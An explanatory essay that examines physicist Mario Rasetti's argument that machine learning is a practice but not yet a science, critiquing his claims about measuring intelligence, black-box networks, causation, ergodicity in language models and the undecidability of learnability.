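# Mario Rasetti's case for a scientific theory of machine learning

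## Who Mario Rasetti is and why he says AI is not yet a science

Mario Rasetti is an Italian theoretical physicist and professor emeritus at the Politecnico di Torino. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is a powerful practice but not yet a science, because engineers build systems that work without a rigorous definition of the intelligence they claim to build or general laws for determining when their methods must fail. He makes this case in short texts for general readers, chiefly a 2019 magazine essay, a 2025 interview and a 2026 university brief.

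### Career and posts

Rasetti comes from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a gas or a magnet from the statistics of its many particles. He has also worked on quantum information, the study of how quantum systems store and process information, and on very large data sets. According to the biographical note to his 2019 essay *Il dato è tratto*, published in the physics magazine *Asimmetrie*, he won the 2011 Majorana Prize for field theory and the Volta medal, and he founded a doctoral school in Turin and directed it for many years.

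In some of his work on data, Rasetti has tried to give a practical trade a theoretical basis. With Emanuela Merelli he proposed a "topological field theory of data". Topology studies the features of a shape that survive stretching, such as the number of its holes. As *Quantum Adiabatic Evolution for Global Optimization in Big Data* (2018) summarizes the proposal, data should form a space with no metric, meaning no fixed distance between points. In most machine learning, by contrast, engineers turn each example into a list of numbers and treat it as a point in a space where distances have meaning.

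Rasetti is no longer president of the ISI Foundation, a Turin centre for research on complex systems and data, although the introduction to his interview in Start Magazine's *L'era delle macchine pensanti* (2025) says he is. The foundation announced Alessandro Vespignani, who builds models of epidemics, as its new president on 6 October 2022 in *Prof. Alessandro Vespignani has been appointed as the new President*. A founding partner confirms the change in Fondazione CRT's *Scientist Alessandro Vespignani is the new President of Isi Foundation*. The ISI Foundation's website lists Vespignani, but not Rasetti, on its board of trustees. The magazine's wording matches a stock speaker biography, The Innovation Group's *Mario Rasetti*, almost phrase for phrase, which probably explains the error.

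Rasetti has also helped to steer a company that applies AI, the field he says is not yet a science. His more recent post is at CENTAI, an AI research company in Turin. According to Intesa Sanpaolo's *CENTAI, an advanced research center for Artificial Intelligence, opens in Turin*, it employs about fifty researchers and works for the bank and for outside firms; the bank owns 49% and the scientific members control 51%. Rasetti was president of its scientific committee in November 2023, when he gave the opening speech described in Politecnico di Torino's *Alumni Convention* (2023), and the publisher Class Editori still gave him that title in May 2025. *AI* (Rasetti, 2026), the brief he wrote for Luiss University in Rome, gives only the Politecnico as his affiliation.

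### How machine learning works

In machine learning, a person doesn't write the rules as in ordinary programming, but writes a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and fits them to a set of examples, called the training set. To make a spam filter, engineers collect messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam. They have the program classify the messages, measure its error with a formula, and have the computer shift each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. They repeat this many thousands of times. The error that matters afterwards is the one on messages outside the training set, since a program that had merely stored its examples would score perfectly on them but be useless for filtering new messages.

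Most current systems are neural networks. A network consists of simple units, and each unit takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a parameter, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The w's and b are the parameters. Units form layers, and each layer passes its output to the next. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. One unit is trivial to understand, but a large network has billions of parameters, and nobody chose any of them by hand.

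A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. It uses the parameters set in training to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text from the text before it. Rasetti's account of this for general readers is misleading. He told Start Magazine that ChatGPT runs through the whole dictionary and checks how often each word stands next to every other word, or one or two steps away. An older kind of language model kept tables of such counts, but an LLM doesn't. The difference matters for his wider argument because nobody can look up the reason for an LLM's output in its billions of parameters, the way they could look up a count in a table.

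### The claim from 2019 to 2026

In October 2019, before he said that AI was not yet a science, Rasetti wrote that scientists were working on a roadmap towards the principles, perhaps even the laws, of intelligence. He compared this search with Newton's discovery of common laws of motion, at a time when a link between the orbits of planets and the turbulence of a fluid seemed unreasonable. He expected the principles of intelligence to be just as surprising, because humans and robots would share them. He thought that thinking machines would come, to some extent, only when people understood how evolution had built the brain, and so found the principles that let it make sense of the world from limited data. Some people instead expect such machines to come from more computing power, and others from better algorithms and more data.

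At a conference on 30 May 2023, Rasetti said that AI was "not yet a science" and that he would rather call it a practice, Class Editori reported the next day. He argued that people must first work out which questions they want to answer and with what tools. He added that even neuroscience offers no definition of intelligence, so it made him smile to see the word attached to ChatGPT.

By the November 2025 interview, Rasetti's main reason had become the lack of a definition of intelligence. He told Start Magazine that AI is a very refined practice but not a science, because nobody can measure intelligence and so nobody can define it rigorously. He said his colleagues have often taken offence at this claim. In the brief of 9 February 2026, he calls AI "a superb technology, but it's not yet a science", and also ranks it as the greatest cultural revolution in human history.

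In 2019 Rasetti held that natural and artificial intelligence differ only in how they are made. But in 2026 he writes that AI is misnamed, that it has little to do with human intelligence, and that it may never be possible to reproduce the brain in anything but biological matter. These positions are hard to reconcile. The Newton comparison depends on brains and machines sharing principles. If brains do something that no machine can do, there is less reason to delay a science of machine learning until there is a science of the brain.

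### His tests for a science

The 2026 brief contains two different arguments for the same verdict. Near the start, Rasetti says that AI is not a science because nobody really knows what intelligence is or how a brain or a machine generates it. Some pages later he turns to what a true science has. Put together, his requirements are these:

- a rigorous definition of intelligence and a way to measure it;
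- no-go theorems, which prove that something cannot be done under stated conditions;
- criteria for choosing the training set, so that learning does not run into an undecidable question, one that the accepted axioms neither prove nor refute;
- an absolute method for deciding whether a correlation is a case of cause and effect.

The list reflects Rasetti's background in physics. He describes training sets as "measurement" sets, as if choosing examples for a network were like choosing what to measure in a laboratory. No-go theorems are also familiar in his field. In quantum information, the no-cloning theorem proves that no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, which saves engineers who know it from spending years trying to build one.

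The last requirement is harder to defend because, if it is meant literally, very few sciences meet it. Medicine, for example, has no absolute method for telling cause from correlation. Medical researchers run randomised trials when possible and otherwise argue about assumptions.

### Can anyone measure intelligence?

Rasetti thinks Alan Turing misdirected the field. In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Rasetti objects that this gives no hint of how to proceed. He also wants a quantity, and a judge's verdict is not one.

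He has tried to construct one. To do it, he told Start Magazine, he had to invent algebras that lack the usual "transitive/commutative" property. The interview contains no details, and the two words mean different things. An operation is commutative if the order of its terms makes no difference, as with 2 × 3 and 3 × 2. A comparison is transitive if A above B and B above C always put A above C. It is easy to see why a measure of intelligence might run into trouble with the second property. Suppose three systems get these marks:

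| System | Language | Mathematics | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

System B beats system A on two tasks out of three, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. No single score can reproduce this ranking, because numbers can't be ordered in a circle. If the marks are added up, all three systems tie. If "more intelligent" behaves this way, an ordinary scale can't capture it, and it is reasonable to look for a different algebra. The interview gives no grounds for judging whether Rasetti's algebras solve the problem.

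In the same answer, he makes the stronger claim that the relation "more (or less) intelligent" is not recursive. A relation is recursive if some program can take any two cases and always finish with a correct yes or no. Even if he is right, Rasetti's step from "we cannot measure it" to "we cannot define it" fails, because a relation can have a rigorous definition without being recursive. For example, whether a given program will ever stop running is an exact question, but Turing proved that no algorithm answers it in every case.

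There is even a definition of intelligence that shows the gap. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected success over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over the environments μ, V is the agent's expected reward in each, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. No algorithm computes K in general, so nobody can calculate the exact score. The definition is rigorous, though many dispute whether it captures what people mean by intelligence. The field lacks an agreed definition that people can also use for measurement, but that is a weaker complaint than Rasetti's.

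He also appeals to Φ, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced. Closer To Truth's *Tononi's Integrated Information Theory* explains that the theory identifies consciousness with a maximally integrated structure of causes and effects in a physical system, and that Φ measures this integration. Critics dispute that a high Φ is enough for consciousness. Rasetti told Start Magazine that even a quantum computer could not evaluate Φ and that the task needs a machine beyond Turing's rules. This looks wrong for a finite system with a finite number of states. Calculating Φ requires searching through the ways of cutting the system into parts, and there are already about 10⁹⁰ ways of cutting 300 elements in two. The search is infeasible in practice but finite, and researchers do compute Φ for very small networks.

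Φ is a measure of consciousness. *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022) treats intelligence as a number and consciousness as a yes-or-no property, and concludes that neither depends on the other. That conclusion is open to dispute, but anyone who wants to use Φ as a step towards measuring intelligence first has to argue that consciousness and intelligence are connected, and Rasetti does not.

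### The cortex and the amygdala

Rasetti's search for a measure stems from his suspicion that AI copied the wrong part of the brain, or too little of it. He traces artificial networks to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described nerve cells in the language of logic. Their model cell fires when enough of its inputs fire. A cell with two inputs computes AND if both must fire and OR if one is enough, and an input that blocks firing gives NOT. An engineer can combine these three operations to build any function that turns strings of 0s and 1s into other such strings. Rasetti says this describes the prefrontal cortex, the seat of rational thought. He says the field has neglected the amygdala, a much older structure that is central to feelings and emotions and has no such logical form.

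Rasetti's account of the history is doubtful. He credits the insight to experiments by Francis Crick, but McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943, when Crick was working on naval mines, decades before he turned to brain research. Their model also idealised nerve cells in general, and the amygdala consists of nerve cells too. Rasetti gives no argument for why it would resist logical description when the cortex does not. Modern networks have moved away from pure logic anyway, since their units pass on graded numbers.

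Rasetti made a stronger point when he told Start Magazine that nobody has yet built an artificial counterpart of the amygdala, and that its exchanges with the cortex are far more complex than anything in an artificial network. If human intelligence depends on emotion, a definition based only on reasoning would leave part of it out. That is a fair objection to the name "artificial intelligence", but it doesn't affect whether someone can explain why training a network works.

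### What a theory of training needs

A theory of training does not need a definition of intelligence, because the problem it has to solve can be stated exactly without one. For the spam filter, the theory would have to predict the error on new messages from the design of the network, the training procedure, the number of examples and the source of the messages. The error is just as well defined for an LLM. If the model gave probability p to the word that actually came next, the standard measure of its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls.

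Rasetti's own examples also suggest that a science can progress without defining what it studies. Newton needed quantities he could measure, but he found the law of gravitation without settling what gravity is. In the 2026 brief, Rasetti quotes a remark he attributes to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that the things the field deals with are all ambiguous or undecidable, and life is the first one listed. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, yet they have genetics and natural selection.

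A definition of intelligence would not supply the missing theory either. Legg and Hutter's formula defines intelligence but does not explain why a network with billions of parameters can handle sentences that were not in its training set. A definition does matter when people claim that one system is more intelligent than another, or that a machine has reached general intelligence, and Rasetti is right to press them to say what they are measuring.

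His 2019 essay comes closest to a question that both demands share. In it, he hoped for the principles that let a brain make sense of the world from limited data. The central problem for a theory of training is also how anything can learn reliably from limited data, and researchers can study that in a spam filter without first settling what intelligence is.

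## Why he calls a trained network a black box

Rasetti complains in the interview and the 2026 brief that the makers of a trained network do not know how it works, although the maker of a tool usually does. In 2019 he did not object to using things nobody understands, and he counted it a benefit of tools that they let people do things without knowing how.

### From a sample to the cave

Rasetti told Start Magazine that machine learning starts from a huge amount of data about a system. Engineers take a subset, estimate whether it shows any tendencies, and extend these to the whole set. Deep learning then repeats this process on its own results, making a representation of the phenomenon, then a representation of that representation, and so on. After a couple of rounds, he said, contact with reality is gone and people are left with a black box, a system whose outputs they can observe but not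 explain.

In the brief, Rasetti explains this with Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall and take them for the real world. On his account, a deep learning system learns to predict how the shadows move, but not that anything casts them. It is even further from reality than the prisoners, because each round replaces the shadows with a new representation, until the system is dealing with a world "𝑛 steps from reality". He similarly says in the interview that when some people witness an event and others have only their description of it, only the witnesses have the truth.

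The cave comparison can't distinguish AI from science, because Rasetti puts scientists in the cave too. He told Start Magazine that researchers have no direct knowledge of what is real and can only build representations from clues. His argument therefore depends on the repetition, and on whether it really loses contact with the world.

A very small network shows that it need not. Take a staircase light with a switch on each floor, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Write x₁ and x₂ for the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down, and let f give 1 if the number in brackets is above zero and 0 otherwise:

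h₁ = f(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

h₂ = f(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

light = f(h₁ − h₂ − 0.5)

The last unit receives only a representation of the switches, but it still gives the right answer in all four cases. No single unit of this kind could do that directly from the switches.

A rumour goes wrong because nobody compares the last version with the event. Training compares the network's final output with the correct answer and uses the error to adjust every layer. A later layer can never recover what an earlier one has dropped, but a spam filter should drop most of a message, since it only needs whatever separates spam from other mail. The correct answers are somebody's record of the world, and a network will learn the mistakes in that record, but every science that relies on instruments has a similar problem.

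Rasetti's picture fits better when engineers train each new model only on text that the previous model wrote. Mistakes can then accumulate, as they do when a rumour spreads.

### The debt to *The Book of Why*

Rasetti's harshest claim is about the programmer, who supposedly cannot say after training what the network calculated or why it worked, and cannot repair it if it fails. The wording follows *The Book of Why* (2018), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, very closely. The matching sentences are in its last chapter, *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*:

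| Book, 2018 | Brief, 2026 |
|---|---|
| "any explicit representation of the environment in which they operate" | "any explicit representation of the environment in which they operate" |
| "the architecture of the network is left free to evolve on its own" | "left free to evolve autonomously" |
| "the programmer has no idea what computations it is performing" | "the programmer has no idea what calculations the network performed" |
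| "she has no idea how to fix it" | "he or she has no idea how to fix it" |
| "information flows in both directions, causal and diagnostic" | "information flows in both directions, causal & diagnostic" |

The first four come in the same order in both texts. Rasetti names neither Pearl nor Mackenzie in the brief.

Rasetti's reliance on Pearl and Mackenzie matters because the passage describes AI as it stood in 2018. They had in mind AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image or board. Rasetti still describes deep learning as convolutional, although the LLMs he discusses in the same brief are transformers, which process each word in relation to the others around it. He also calls the method "DRL", which normally stands for deep reinforcement learning, or learning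 by trial and reward. That term suits AlphaGo better than deep learning in general.

Pearl and Mackenzie also concluded from AlphaGo that knowledge of deep learning was entirely empirical and came with no guarantees. This is easier to defend than the line about the programmer. In their account, AlphaGo's makers could not have predicted whether it would beat the best human in one year, two or five, but they tried it and it worked.

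### What the programmer does know

Designers normally set a network's architecture, which is the number of layers, the number of units in each and how they connect, and training changes only the parameters. Some engineers use a search program to select the architecture, but they decide which options it searches.

The reality that the network learns from doesn't normally change at every step either. A spam filter is trained on the same labeled messages repeatedly, and only its internal representation of them changes. Reinforcement learning comes closer to Rasetti's description, because a program like AlphaGo produces new games to learn from as it improves, but the rules for winning stay the same.

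Anyone who has a network's parameters can print every multiplication and addition behind an output, but may still not know what those steps mean. The steps are easy to explain for the staircase network. The unit h₁ is 1 when at least one switch is up, h₂ is 1 when both are, and the last unit checks that h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Nobody can yet explain the whole calculation of a large language model this way.

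Rasetti is half right about repairs. Engineers do fix networks, usually by adding examples of the case that failed, training further and testing again. But they often can't identify the parameters at fault or be sure that the fix hasn't broken something else. This problem is older than deep learning. Pearl and Mackenzie complain that when the rule-based AI systems of the 1970s and early 1980s misbehaved, nobody could pinpoint what needed repair.

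### Three different questions

"Why does it work?" can mean at least three things: why the network gave a particular output for a particular input, what it computes in general, or why training on a limited set of examples produced a network that also works on other examples.

Suppose the staircase light is on because one switch is up and the other is down. Moving either switch would turn it off. Explainability methods mostly explain outputs in this way. They vary parts of the input and record how the output changes, or calculate how sensitive the output is to each part. If a bank's program rejects a loan application, such a method might show that a slightly higher income would have changed the result. The applicant can use that explanation even if nobody knows the program's general rule.

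In general terms, the network computes whether exactly one switch is up. It does this by checking whether at least one is up and whether both are. Interpretability research aims to find such rules inside large networks.

The problem of generalisation appears if the training set leaves out the position with both switches up. The rules "at least one switch is up" and "exactly one switch is up" both fit the other three examples, but they give different answers for the missing case. Training could end at either rule. A theory of learning would have to explain which one training tends to produce and when that rule is correct. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) says this theory is still at an early stage and that its analyses often rest on assumptions too unrealistic to apply to the networks people use.

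Rasetti asks all three questions without separating them. He lists a lack of transparency among AI's weaknesses, meaning that people cannot always comprehend its decisions, and this complaint is about single outputs. His remark that the programmer doesn't know what the network calculated concerns the network's general rule, and his phrase "why they worked" leads to the question of generalisation. This last question bears most directly on his verdict that AI is not yet a science. Even if a bank could give every applicant a true and useful reason for its decision, the theory of learning would still be missing. Rasetti does not use the word "explainability" in the 2019 essay, the interview or the brief.

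### Correlation and causation

Rasetti also objects that machines find correlations but not causes. He told Start Magazine that AI cannot tell whether one of two correlated events causes the other or whether they coincide by chance. He also said that 80% of human knowledge is causal, but gave no source for the figure.

A small example shows the difficulty. Let X and Y each be 0 or 1, with each value equally likely, and let the two agree with probability 0.8. In a long run of records, both are 1 in 40% of cases, both are 0 in 40%, and they differ in the other 20%. At least two mechanisms produce exactly these records:

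- X causes Y: a fair coin sets X, and Y then copies it with probability 0.8.
- Y causes X: a fair coin sets Y, and X then copies it with probability 0.8.

Suppose someone sets X to 1. If X causes Y, then Y is 1 with probability 0.8. If Y causes X, the coin flip has already determined Y, and the probability stays at 0.5. Collecting more records can't distinguish these cases, because both mechanisms produce the same proportions. A hidden common cause could produce them too. If X and Y each independently match a third coin with probability of about 0.887, they agree 80% of the time, and setting X has no effect on Y.

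*Megapost about causality*, a long summary of *The Book of Why*, sets out Pearl's notation for the difference. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among the cases where somebody observes X, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y after somebody has set X. The two mechanisms in the example have the same P(Y | X) but different P(Y | do(X)). A low barometer reading goes with rain, but, as Pearl and Mackenzie point out, turning the dial by hand won't cause any.

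The argument is sound, but the limit it establishes comes from the records and would hold for any method of analysing them. A human statistician with the same table would also need either an experiment or an assumption about how the data arose. Pearl and Mackenzie hold that causal questions always need a model of the process behind the data, but they allow that machines as well as people might come up with the model.

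Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) reported Pearl's harsher view that the achievements of machine learning at the time amounted to "just curve fitting". In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning*, Pearl (2018) argued that systems working in a statistical, "model-free" mode cannot reason about interventions. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) agrees that a network can make a prediction without representing why it holds, but denies that networks are free of models, because their design and training build in unstated assumptions. For example, a convolutional network looks for the same patterns in every part of an image, which assumes that a pattern matters wherever it appears.

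In the brief, Rasetti writes that machines learn almost nothing causal unless their training examples explicitly state what causes what. That exception covers more than he seems to notice, because the text used to train an LLM states causes all the time, in textbooks, reports of medical trials and people's accounts of what broke their boiler. An LLM can therefore answer the barometer question correctly. AI agents can also experiment. An agent that changes one line of a program and runs it again is setting X and observing Y.

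A 2019 TechTalks review of *The Book of Why* put deep learning on the lowest rung of Pearl's "ladder of causation", where a system only observes. The two higher rungs are acting on the world and imagining alternatives. The lowest rung no longer describes agents that run their own tests, but it is still hard to know when a network will mistake a correlation for a cause if nobody has written down the answer.

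### Is there any mystery at all?

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the term "black box" altogether. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, they argue that people know how networks work because people designed and built them. Engineers know the structure, the purpose and the mathematical function they want the network to approximate. In their view, unpredictable behaviour is no reason to call networks mysterious, because all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", sometimes behave in ways that nobody can predict or control. They suspect that talk of mystery helps to sell AI.

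They are right about the mechanism, and this counts against Rasetti's claim that the programmer has no idea what the network calculated. But the network may learn a different function from the one engineers intended. In the staircase example with one position missing, the network may have learned "at least one" even though the designer knows the architecture, the examples and the goal. Testing the fourth position would show whether it had. However, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) possible black-and-white images of 1,000 pixels. Nobody can test them all, so somebody has to examine the inside of the network to work out what it does.

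Guest and her co-authors are closer to Rasetti on whether AI explains anything than their attack on the black box suggests. In Daniela Tafani's paraphrase on the Nexa mailing list (2026), they argue that what people do not understand is the data and the processes in the world that generate them. Fitting statistical models to data, whether one regression or a billion, never explains them, and only science can. Another member of the list replied that the real trouble is reproducibility, since nobody can repeat the training of a giant network on a home computer. That is a problem of cost and access, and a company that could afford to repeat the training would still not know what the steps mean.

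Interpretability researchers aim to understand the computational mechanisms behind what networks can do, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). *On optimism for interpretability*, by Goodfire, a company that works on the problem, describes tools that break down a network's internal activity into "features", which represent concepts, and "circuits", which combine features into algorithms. Unlike someone who has only a table of records, these researchers can also intervene anywhere in the network. If they force h₂ to 0 in the staircase network, the light stays on with both switches up, so they know that h₂ turns it off.

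Goodfire reports that researchers have found circuits that people can interpret, meaningful structure in networks' internal activity, and patterns in how language and image models handle different types of information. These findings suggest that at least some parts of a trained network are easier to understand than Rasetti suggests.

A list of what each part does would still not explain what the network computes. Each hidden unit in the staircase network has one clear job, but whether the light comes on for "at least one", "both" or "exactly one" depends on how the last unit combines their outputs. A single concept can also be spread out. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam, describes vision models in which "rabbit" takes up several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Balsam expects different parts of a network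 to need different tools.

Even a complete account of one network would describe what training had produced, but not explain why training on those examples led to those circuits or predict how well the same method would work with a different training set.

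## What he wants mathematics and complexity science to explain

Rasetti uses statistical mechanics to partly explain why LLMs work so well. An interviewer for Start Magazine asked him about abilities that appear suddenly in large models. Physicists call such a sudden change a phase transition, as when water freezes. Rasetti replied that phase transitions presuppose ergodicity, which he defined as every possible configuration having the same probability of being reached. He said Chomsky taught us that language cannot be ergodic, so it is puzzling that LLMs work. His explanation is that their billions of parameters make the system noisy enough for a probability distribution that assumes ergodicity. He added that this will soon make the energy costs exorbitant.

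### Noise and ergodicity

Rasetti's definition is too narrow. A system is ergodic if, followed for long enough, it visits its possible states in their overall proportions, which need not be equal. Suppose rain follows a dry day with probability 0.1, and a dry day follows a wet one with probability 0.3. In the long run 75% of days are dry, whatever the weather on the first day, so the system is ergodic even though dry days are three times as likely as wet ones. An example of a non-ergodic system is a coin picked at random from a pair, one with two heads and the other with two tails, and then tossed forever. Over many repetitions of this process half of all tosses are heads, but any single run is all heads or all tails.

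Equal probabilities do apply to an isolated physical system with a fixed energy. If the system exchanges heat with its surroundings, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is the temperature. This is probably the distribution Rasetti has in mind, because an LLM uses the same formula to turn its scores for possible next words into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

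Here zᵢ is the score of word i, and T is a number chosen by whoever runs the model. If three words score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 10 they are 37%, 33% and 30%.

The formula doesn't need ergodicity, because it can express any list of positive probabilities by setting each score to log pᵢ at T = 1. The parameters stay fixed after training, so they don't supply noise. The same text leads to the same scores, and chance enters only when the program draws a word. Enough noise to make all words equally likely would turn the output into random words from the dictionary.

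There are problems with both of Rasetti's premises too. When a magnet cools below its critical temperature, it settles into one of two opposite directions and stops visiting the states that belong to the other. This is a textbook phase transition in which ergodicity breaks down. Chomsky's best-known argument, from the 1950s, was that no machine with a fixed number of internal states can produce English word by word, because any number of nested clauses can separate an "if" from its "then". This does not show that language is non-ergodic. No such machine can reproduce the output of a program that writes independent sentences from a grammar with unlimited nesting, but that output is still ergodic. Language may well be non-ergodic for a different reason, which is that the word frequencies in a cookery book, however long, never approach those of English as a whole.

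Chomsky's argument does count against the word-counting model that Rasetti mistakes for ChatGPT. Counts of nearby words can't connect an "if" with a "then" ten words later. Counting longer sequences helps little, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, most of which never occur in any text. A transformer instead represents each word as a list of numbers and compares it with the earlier words in the passage to calculate how much each should affect the prediction. It can therefore link distant words even in a combination nobody has written before.

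Training is noisy because engineers usually calculate each adjustment from a small random batch of examples. Rasetti's physics would apply if the parameters wandered long enough to visit their possible settings in the proportions e^(−E/T), with training error in place of energy. But according to *Report of the workshop "The Complexity of Artificial Learning"* (2022), which came out of two meetings at Italy's National Research Council, existing training methods do not sample settings in this way. The report treats learning as a process out of equilibrium, which undermines Rasetti's argument, though it agrees with him that complexity science is the place to look for an explanation.

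### What Ben-David's theorem is about

Rasetti also wants mathematics to settle the question of learnability. He writes in the brief that the choice of training set can lead to scenarios that are "undecidable according to Gödel", and he names the computer scientist Shai Ben-David. He almost certainly means a theorem that Ben-David and four colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019, after a first version, *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017).

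The theorem departs from an older theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. In that theory, a family of rules is learnable if some fixed number of random examples, whatever their source, is enough to find a rule that probably has a small error. Theorists measure how rich a family is by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Suppose a spam filter scores each message and flags those above a threshold. With one message, the threshold can be set to flag it or let it through. With two, no threshold flags only the lower-scoring message, so the VC dimension is 1.

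A family is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, as *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) sets out. The number of examples needed is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

where d is the VC dimension, ε the error allowed and δ the chance of failure allowed. This is already a no-go theorem of the kind that Rasetti says a true science has: if the VC dimension is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough for every source. The theory also has a criterion for the training set, which is to draw it at random from the source that the system will face.

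Ben-David and his colleagues studied a different task, "estimating the maximum" (EMX). Lev Reyzin, in *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, gives their example of aiming advertisements at a website's most frequent visitors without knowing in advance who will visit. In the mathematical version, each possible visitor is a real number between 0 and 1, and only finitely many ever visit. The learner sees m random visits and must name a finite set that contains the next visitor with probability at least 2/3. Naming only the visitors already seen isn't enough, because m is fixed in advance and there may be billions of equally likely visitors.

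The task would be easy if the visitors were whole numbers, because the learner could name every number up to the largest one seen. This fails only if all m visits fall in a lower range that holds less than 2/3 of the probability, so with three visits the chance of failure is below (2/3)³, or about 30%. The method doesn't work for real numbers, because there are infinitely many below any given one.

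The proof restates the learning task as a compression game. Alice receives m + 1 numbers and sends m of them to Bob, who must answer with a finite set containing all m + 1. The learning task can be solved if and only if they have a winning method for some m. A learner that needs d examples gives them such a method when Alice has slightly more than 3d/2 numbers. Bob runs the learner on every selection of d numbers from those he receives and combines the resulting sets. If this failed no matter which number Alice left out, the learner's answer could never include any of her numbers outside its sample. It would then contain at most d of her more than 3d/2 numbers, which is less than two thirds, so the learner would fail when all her numbers were equally likely.

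Whether Alice and Bob can win depends on how many real numbers there are. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, and the continuum hypothesis is the claim that no size of infinity lies between the two. If it is true, the real numbers can be put in an unusual order in which the predecessors of each one can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Alice can then compress three numbers to two. She takes the number that comes last in this order and finds the other two on its numbered list of predecessors. She sends Bob the last number, followed by whichever of the other two is later on the list. Bob answers with both numbers and everything on the list before the second.

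More generally, K. P. Hart's *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019) explains that a winning method exists if and only if the gap contains finitely many sizes of infinity. The standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, neither prove nor refute that the number is finite, so they don't settle whether the task is learnable.

The training examples in this theorem are drawn at random, and the question is whether any method works for every distribution. Choosing different data could neither cause nor fix the undecidability, so Rasetti's claim that an incorrect choice of training data can lead to it doesn't follow from the theorem.

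The difficulty also disappears on a real computer, which can store only finitely many different numbers. Hart points out that it disappears even for the infinite set of fractions, because Alice and Bob can adapt their method for whole numbers. Hart also objects that the theorem allows "methods" that are only abstract functions, with no procedure for calculating them. Hart shows that no learner exists if it must be Borel measurable, a mild condition that rules out the wildest functions, and concludes that EMX learning is impossible rather than undecidable. Reyzin accepted that the result might have no practical importance.

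Later work supports Rasetti better. In *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, Taylor (2019) distinguishes statements that the axioms leave open from problems that no algorithm can solve. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* addresses a problem of the second kind, proving that no algorithm can always tell whether a family's VC dimension is finite. For example, one can build a family that gets richer with every step a certain program takes. Its VC dimension is finite only if the program eventually stops, and Turing showed that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) adds that some families are PAC learnable in principle although no computer program can learn them.

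These are limits on machine learning, but they too concern families of rules and not the choice of examples. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* shows that no quantity like the VC dimension, which can be checked on finitely many points and rules at a time, can characterise learnability in EMX. The theory Rasetti wants therefore can't rest on one such number if it is to cover every kind of learning.

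### Describing data by shape

Rasetti's own attempt at new mathematics is the topological field theory of data that he planned with Emanuela Merelli. Four data points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 can illustrate the basic technique. It joins any two points no more than r apart and fills in every triangle whose three sides are joined. While r is below 1, there are four separate pieces. At r = 1, the sides appear and form a loop around an empty middle. At r = √2, about 1.41, the diagonals appear and the middle fills in. The record "one loop, from 1 to 1.41" describes the shape of the data, and a loop that lasts over a long range of r is less likely to be an accident. This standard technique still starts from distances, but it keeps only their information about shape.

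In *The Topological Field Theory of Data* (2015), Rasetti and Merelli proposed to add ideas from physics and the theory of formal languages. A field in physics assigns a quantity to every point of space, and in a topological field theory the results depend only on the shape of that space. They wanted to apply this to spaces of data, then treat the patterns they found as a language whose meaning depends on context. The end product would be an automaton, an abstract machine that accepts or rejects strings of symbols. In *Topological Field Theory of Data* (2016), they described this method as developed "at least as scheme".

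The programme appears to have produced no result about neural networks. Merelli and other colleagues have used related methods to detect epileptic seizures and to study immune networks, in papers cited in *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019). Those papers use topology to analyse data and do not address why training works. *Quantum Adiabatic Evolution for Global Optimization in Big Data*, a master's thesis that thanks Rasetti for his guidance, suggests mapping the states of a neural network to states of quantum matter, but its simulations use the settings of a dye laser. Rasetti does not mention the topological theory in the 2025 interview or the 2026 brief.

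### Electricity before Maxwell, steam before thermodynamics

Other scientists agree with Rasetti that practice has overtaken theory. Tomaso Poggio, who studies the theory of learning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in FBK Magazine's *Comprendere l'IA* (2023) that people use deep learning devices without knowing very well why they work. He compares this with the history of electricity, most fully in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* (2026). Volta's battery of 1800 was the first continuous source of current, and electrochemistry, motors and generators followed before Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism came in 1864. Poggio places AI somewhere between Volta and Maxwell.

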